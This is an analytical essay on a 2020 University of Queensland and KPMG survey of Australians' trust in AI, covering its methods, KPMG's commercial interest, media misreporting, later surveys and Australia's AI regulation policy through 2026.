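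Codes of conduct were almost as popular as regular reviews by outsiders, even though an organisation can write and police its own code. The same respondents had little faith in companies to regulate AI, and most thought that companies used it for financial gain. If they had been weighing how strict each check was, a company's own code should have been much less popular. Many probably approved of any measure with "ethics" in its name.

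All five statements were also worded in the same direction, so people who tend to agree with survey statements would raise every figure. When the 2025 study used a statement worded in the opposite direction, 20% of people in advanced economies agreed that there was too much regulation of AI, 45% disagreed and 35% were neutral or didn't know. Those who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by more than two to one, but they were not a majority.

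A better test would be to mention an independent review to a random half of respondents and compare how willing each half is to use the system. O'Neill reports that 83% of Australians in the 2025 study said they would be more willing to trust AI with regulation in place, but this result also relies on people predicting their own reactions.

### KPMG's commercial interest

KPMG had a stake in these answers because it sells assurance services and stands to gain if companies decide they need outside reviews of their AI. It would also gain from new regulation, because companies pay for advice on how to comply.

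Within weeks, KPMG used the survey in a companion report, *Achieving Trustworthy AI*, which Gillespie and colleagues published in November 2020. In the foreword, Alison Kitchen, then chairman of KPMG Australia, cites the survey's figures on low trust but not its finding that a majority supported developing and using AI. Kitchen then presents the report as the answer to how an organisation can achieve trustworthy AI.

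That answer is a model with six parts: organisational alignment, data, algorithms, security, legal and ethics. Each part describes good practice. Under algorithms, for instance, organisations should keep an audit trail so that they can reproduce earlier results. Much of this advice is sensible, but it is also a list of work that a firm like KPMG can sell. The head of KPMG's audit, assurance and risk consulting business explains in the report how AI helps compensate bank customers for past breaches, and says that without it "we couldn't do the work".

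KPMG was still recommending the same mechanisms when the 2023 study came out. Mabbott advised organisations to adopt codes of conduct, independent ethics reviews and certifications, according to the University of Queensland.

KPMG's commercial interest does not make the findings wrong, and they don't appear to have been shaped to please the firm. Some were awkward for it. Commercial organisations, which are among KPMG's clients, were the least trusted group in the survey, and certificates were the least popular of the five mechanisms.

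Like the 2023 report, the 2025 summary from the University of Melbourne and KPMG states that the university's team led the research and that KPMG helped fund it. The 2020 report has no such statement, and three of its five KPMG advisers were also in the advisory group for the 2025 study. University leadership protects against distorted results, but it does less to ensure that a survey includes inconvenient questions. The 2020 survey had no question about whether people would accept a more expensive or slower service in return for an ethics review, and a firm that sells such reviews had little reason to suggest one.

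## What became of the survey in Australian policy debate, and did later surveys agree?

When the survey came out in October 2020, coverage on Australian business and technology sites focused mainly on distrust. In *AI has a credibility problem*, published on an IT trade site, Player (2020) reported that only one in three Australians were willing to trust AI. The article also included remarks by Kevin Bloch, a former Cisco executive, about the technology's promise in cancer detection and vaccine research.

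Player overstated people's willingness to share information with AI, describing just under half of the public as comfortable with giving it their personal data when only 28% were willing to do so. Player also put the share who approved of or embraced AI at 25%, although the published figures add up to 23%.

Other outlets made bigger mistakes. In the survey, 57% of Australians supported the development and use of AI in general, and 17% opposed it. Yet Dynamic Business' *Australians have little trust in Artificial intelligence, new study shows* opens by claiming that Australians were generally unwilling to "sign off on" widespread use of AI, because fewer than a quarter approved of it. The confusion comes from the question on acceptance, where "approve" was the second most favourable of five answers. People who were simply content with AI could choose "accept", and 65% chose that or a more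 favourable answer.

SmartCompany's *Only 16% of Australians approve of AI* has the same problem. The headline also gives 96% as the share who wanted AI to be "better regulated", but only 45% disagreed that current laws were enough to make AI safe, less than half the share the headline suggested.

The researchers share some of the blame, because Curtis and colleagues gave their own article in The Conversation a headline saying that Australians wanted AI "to be better regulated" and left out the finding that most people supported AI in general. They also proposed a public course in AI literacy, which the news stories did not mention. It would be modelled on a government-backed course in Finland that had already enrolled more than 530,000 students.

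### How KPMG used the survey with government

KPMG itself made the clearest use of the survey in policy. The firm made a submission on the government's planned AI Action Plan in December 2020 and another in May 2022 to the Digital Technology Taskforce, which was consulting on how to regulate AI and automated decisions. The second submission, *Automated Decision Making and AI Regulation*, opens with an argument based on the survey. KPMG lists the four main factors from the path model, notes that confidence in current law was the strongest, and concludes that better law would raise trust and therefore adoption. The first of its 13 recommendations is to address the public's lack of trust by ensuring sufficient regulation. KPMG did not mention that the survey could not show whether confidence in the law or trust came first.

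KPMG was also imprecise about the survey. It called the survey "KPMG's research" and attributed the 96% to its companion report, *Achieving Trustworthy AI*. It then wrote that the public was "near unanimous" in expecting companies and government to manage AI's problems carefully and in expecting existing regulators to take the lead. The survey supports the first claim, but 59% of respondents selected existing regulators, fewer than selected the government.

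KPMG asked for fairly strict regulation, with an enforceable framework, a certification regime and a lead body to develop and enforce AI legislation. It suggested that the taskforce consider making the voluntary AI ethics principles compulsory and requiring companies to prove that they comply. It also suggested considering whether some uses of AI are incompatible with a liberal democracy. It balanced these proposals with requests that business would welcome, such as full industry consultation and a "sandbox" where firms can try out products under lighter rules.

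In the most useful part of the submission, which does not draw on the survey, KPMG's lawyers tried to identify which laws were failing. They wrote that the Privacy Act lets people ask an organisation to correct their personal information, but that they cannot use this right to have an automated decision reviewed when it relied on the wrong data. Surveillance laws mostly cover devices installed in a particular place, while AI can analyse people from anywhere. In principle, discrimination law applies to decisions made with AI. None of these laws defines AI or expressly covers it.

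One of KPMG's own examples shows that existing law can still work. The company Clearview collected Australians' photographs from social media without their consent and turned them into biometric templates for matching faces. The privacy regulator found that Clearview had breached four of Australia's privacy principles, none of which mentions AI.

KPMG also compared Australian law with the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made entirely by machine. Even that right would probably not have covered the four systems in the survey, because a person made the final decision in each.

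The submission presented the survey's findings to officials, but it is not known whether they changed anyone's mind. A later policy that resembles one of KPMG's recommendations would not prove that they did, because many other groups were asking for similar things.

### What officials cited instead

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* was the first in a series of briefings on long-term issues. Two of its 54 notes cite the 2023 study by the University of Queensland and KPMG, and none cites the 2020 survey. One of the two gives the share of Australians willing to trust AI as 34%, relative to Brazil, India, China, South Africa and Singapore.

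That comparison probably explains the choice. A survey of one country can show that a third of people trust AI, but it gives officials no way to tell whether a third is low. The newer study covered 17 countries and was also only months old.

Even then, the survey was one source among many. The department consulted 15 community organisations, nine organisations from industry, academia and youth groups, and 16 government agencies. It also drew on its own research into trust in public services, the privacy regulator's 2023 survey of public attitudes and the Royal Commission into Robodebt, the government's unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts. The briefing was about public services, so evidence of how people judge government agencies was at least as relevant as their views on AI.

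### Did Australians' trust in AI change?

Lockey and colleagues wanted their survey to be a benchmark for tracking attitudes over time. In June 2021 the University of Queensland's *Australians lack trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced results from the first follow-up, a survey of more than 6,000 people in Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. It reported that 72% of people did not trust AI, "with Australians leading the pack".

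The 72% almost certainly includes people who were neutral. With neutral answers included, the 2020 survey had already found that 69% of Australians did not trust AI in general and 73% did not trust the specific AI systems. The announcement gives no separate Australian trust figure to support the claim that Australia led the other countries. The only Australian figure it gives is that 61% thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, compared with 47% across the five countries.

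It is also unclear whether the Australians in the 2021 results were new respondents. The share who disagreed that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated was 59% in 2020 and 61% in 2021. Reusing all 2,575 answers from 2020 should have given 59% again, but a subset of them could easily have given 61%. The average of about 1,200 people per country fits either a subset or a fresh sample. The 2021 results are therefore best left out of any trend for Australia.

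The two larger studies are more useful. The 2023 study, based on answers from 2022, found that 34% of Australians were willing to trust AI. Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country study, based on answers from 2024, put the figure at 36%. Each study surveyed about 1,000 Australians, so the two-point gap could easily be due to chance.

| | 2020: AI in general | 2020: specific AI systems | 2024: all versions combined |
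|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 31 | 27 | 36 |
| Think AI is technically able | 56 | 44 | 54 |
| Think benefits outweigh risks | 43 | 32 | 30 |

*Percentage of Australian respondents.*

The rise since 2020 is too large to put down to chance. The later figures combine answers about AI in general with answers about specific uses. Combining the 2020 answers in the same way gives 28% or 29%, depending on how many people the researchers assigned to each version of the survey, so the increase is seven or eight points.

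The higher average may still not reflect a change in attitudes, because the examples changed. In the 2024 questions, Gillespie and colleagues kept healthcare and human resources, dropped policing and investment, and added generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Many respondents had used such tools by then. People who would not trust a system that predicts crime might well trust one that helps them write a letter, so the new examples alone could have raised the average.

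The trust measure combines people's willingness to share information with an AI system and their willingness to rely on its output. In 2020, Australians were slightly less willing to share than to rely, but people in the 47-country study were more willing to share. For healthcare, 57% would share information and 48% would rely on the output. People may have got used to typing personal details into chatbots while learning that the answers can be wrong. Because the trust score combines the two, it can stay level while one rises and the other falls.

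The researchers analysed reliance separately from perceived trustworthiness when they looked at change over time. Across the 17 countries in both studies, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% in 2022 to 43% in 2024. The share who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56%, and the share who were worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people became more aware of AI's limits as they used it more.

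Individual countries differed widely from these averages. Willingness to rely on AI fell in 12 of the 17 countries, and in Japan it dropped from 43% to 21%. National opinion seldom moves that fast, so a change in the panel or the translation may explain part of the drop. Smaller problems of the same kind could affect any country's trend.

Australians did become less convinced that AI was worth the risk. In 2024 only 30% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of the 47 countries. The comparable figure for 2020 is between 34% and 38%, again depending on the size of the groups. Internationally, the share fell in 15 of the 17 countries.

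By 2024, half of Australians used AI regularly, while 36% were willing to trust it, so at least 14% used it regularly without being willing to trust it. In 2020, Lockey and colleagues had warned that people would be slow to adopt AI if it did not prove worthy of trust. Low trust may have slowed adoption, but it did not prevent it.

### Was trust at a record low in 2025?

Shortly before the May 2025 federal election, the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published a scorecard of the parties' AI policies. The accompanying release, EIN Presswire's *Study Reveals Record-Low Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, used new University of Melbourne and KPMG figures to claim that Australians' trust in AI had fallen to a record low.

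This is wrong for willingness to trust, the main measure in the series, on which the Australian figure was the highest of the three, not the lowest. People's willingness to rely on AI did fall internationally, but that figure is an average for 17 countries and can't show a record low for Australia. The campaigners would have had better evidence for saying that fewer Australians than before thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks.

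The release overstates two other findings. It claims that half of Australians had experienced or seen harm from AI. Gillespie and colleagues report 37%, averaged over a list of negative outcomes, though some outcomes on the list may well have reached half. The release also claims that more than three-quarters wanted "stronger regulation", but 77% had agreed only that regulation is necessary. SmartCompany made much the same mistake in 2020. The release was right that fewer than a third of Australians thought existing safeguards were adequate.

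### Evidence from outside the series

All these studies come from the same research group and sponsor, so an outside survey is a valuable check. The Tech Policy Design Institute, a Canberra think tank, surveyed more than 2,300 Australians and ran focus groups. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 44% had little or no trust that AI would be used responsibly, and 1% had complete trust. The question was as much about the people who use AI as about AI itself, so the 44% can't be added to the earlier trend, but it does support the general picture of a wary public.

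The institute found that 85% of Australians backed government oversight of AI. Those who broadly understood the technology were 39% more likely to favour regulation than those who knew little about it, which is evidence against the idea that people want AI regulated because they don't understand it. In the 2020 survey, people more familiar with AI trusted it slightly more, so knowing more about AI seems compatible with both trusting it and wanting it regulated.

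The institute's findings about behaviour are weaker. Seventy per cent said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place, but they were again predicting their own behaviour. Nearly half said they were open to AI but waiting for safeguards, and another 40% said they already used it but would be more comfortable with better governance. That leaves little more than a tenth for everyone else, including people who are happy with AI as it is and people who want nothing to do with it. The available answers may have steered people towards mentioning rules.

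### Where policy stands

In December 2025 the Australian Government released its National AI Plan, which relies mainly on existing laws and regulators and does not create a general AI act. The AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to assess the risks of advanced AI, began operating in June 2026. Neither the plan nor the institute is the stronger legal framework that Lockey and colleagues called for in 2020, or the enforceable one that KPMG proposed in 2022.

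The case for the government's approach is that privacy, consumer and discrimination law already apply to AI, so a separate act might duplicate them and discourage investment. The Clearview decision supports the claim that existing law applies. KPMG Australia accepted that existing law was not in itself a barrier to using AI, but argued that it was poorly adapted to the harms AI can cause and that the resulting uncertainty held businesses back.

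Critics of light regulation make a similar economic argument. Johanna Weaver, who runs the Tech Policy Design Institute, told Lagonsin that AI regulation "isn't red tape" but the foundation for trust and adoption. This is almost the same argument as the 2020 survey's, and it still lacks a direct test. Researchers could test it by comparing trust before and after a new law that people had heard of, or between people who know about a law and similar people who don't.

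Some of the evidence that people cite for new law is about assurances that companies could provide without it. Gillespie and colleagues report that 83% of Australians would be more willing to trust AI if assurances were in place, such as international standards, responsible governance and checks on accuracy. The figure doesn't show whether people would believe a company that said it had provided these assurances.

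In the institute's survey, 49% preferred rules for particular sectors, alone or together with an AI act, so public opinion does not clearly favour a single act. This gives some support to a government that wants to work through existing regulators, provided they write rules for AI in areas such as healthcare, education and law enforcement, where people's expectations were highest.

Public confidence in the government may also be higher than the 2020 survey suggested. Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, reported soon after the plan's release that Australians trusted government more than anyone else to design balanced rules for AI. In 2020 they had more confidence in universities and defence agencies than in government to regulate it. Opinion may have shifted, but people also associate designing rules with government, which may explain some of the difference. Minderoo's respondents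 said their trust would increase with clear rules on agreed harms, stronger privacy protection, and more openness about when AI is used in decisions that affect them. The last two overlap with the gaps KPMG's lawyers described in 2022.
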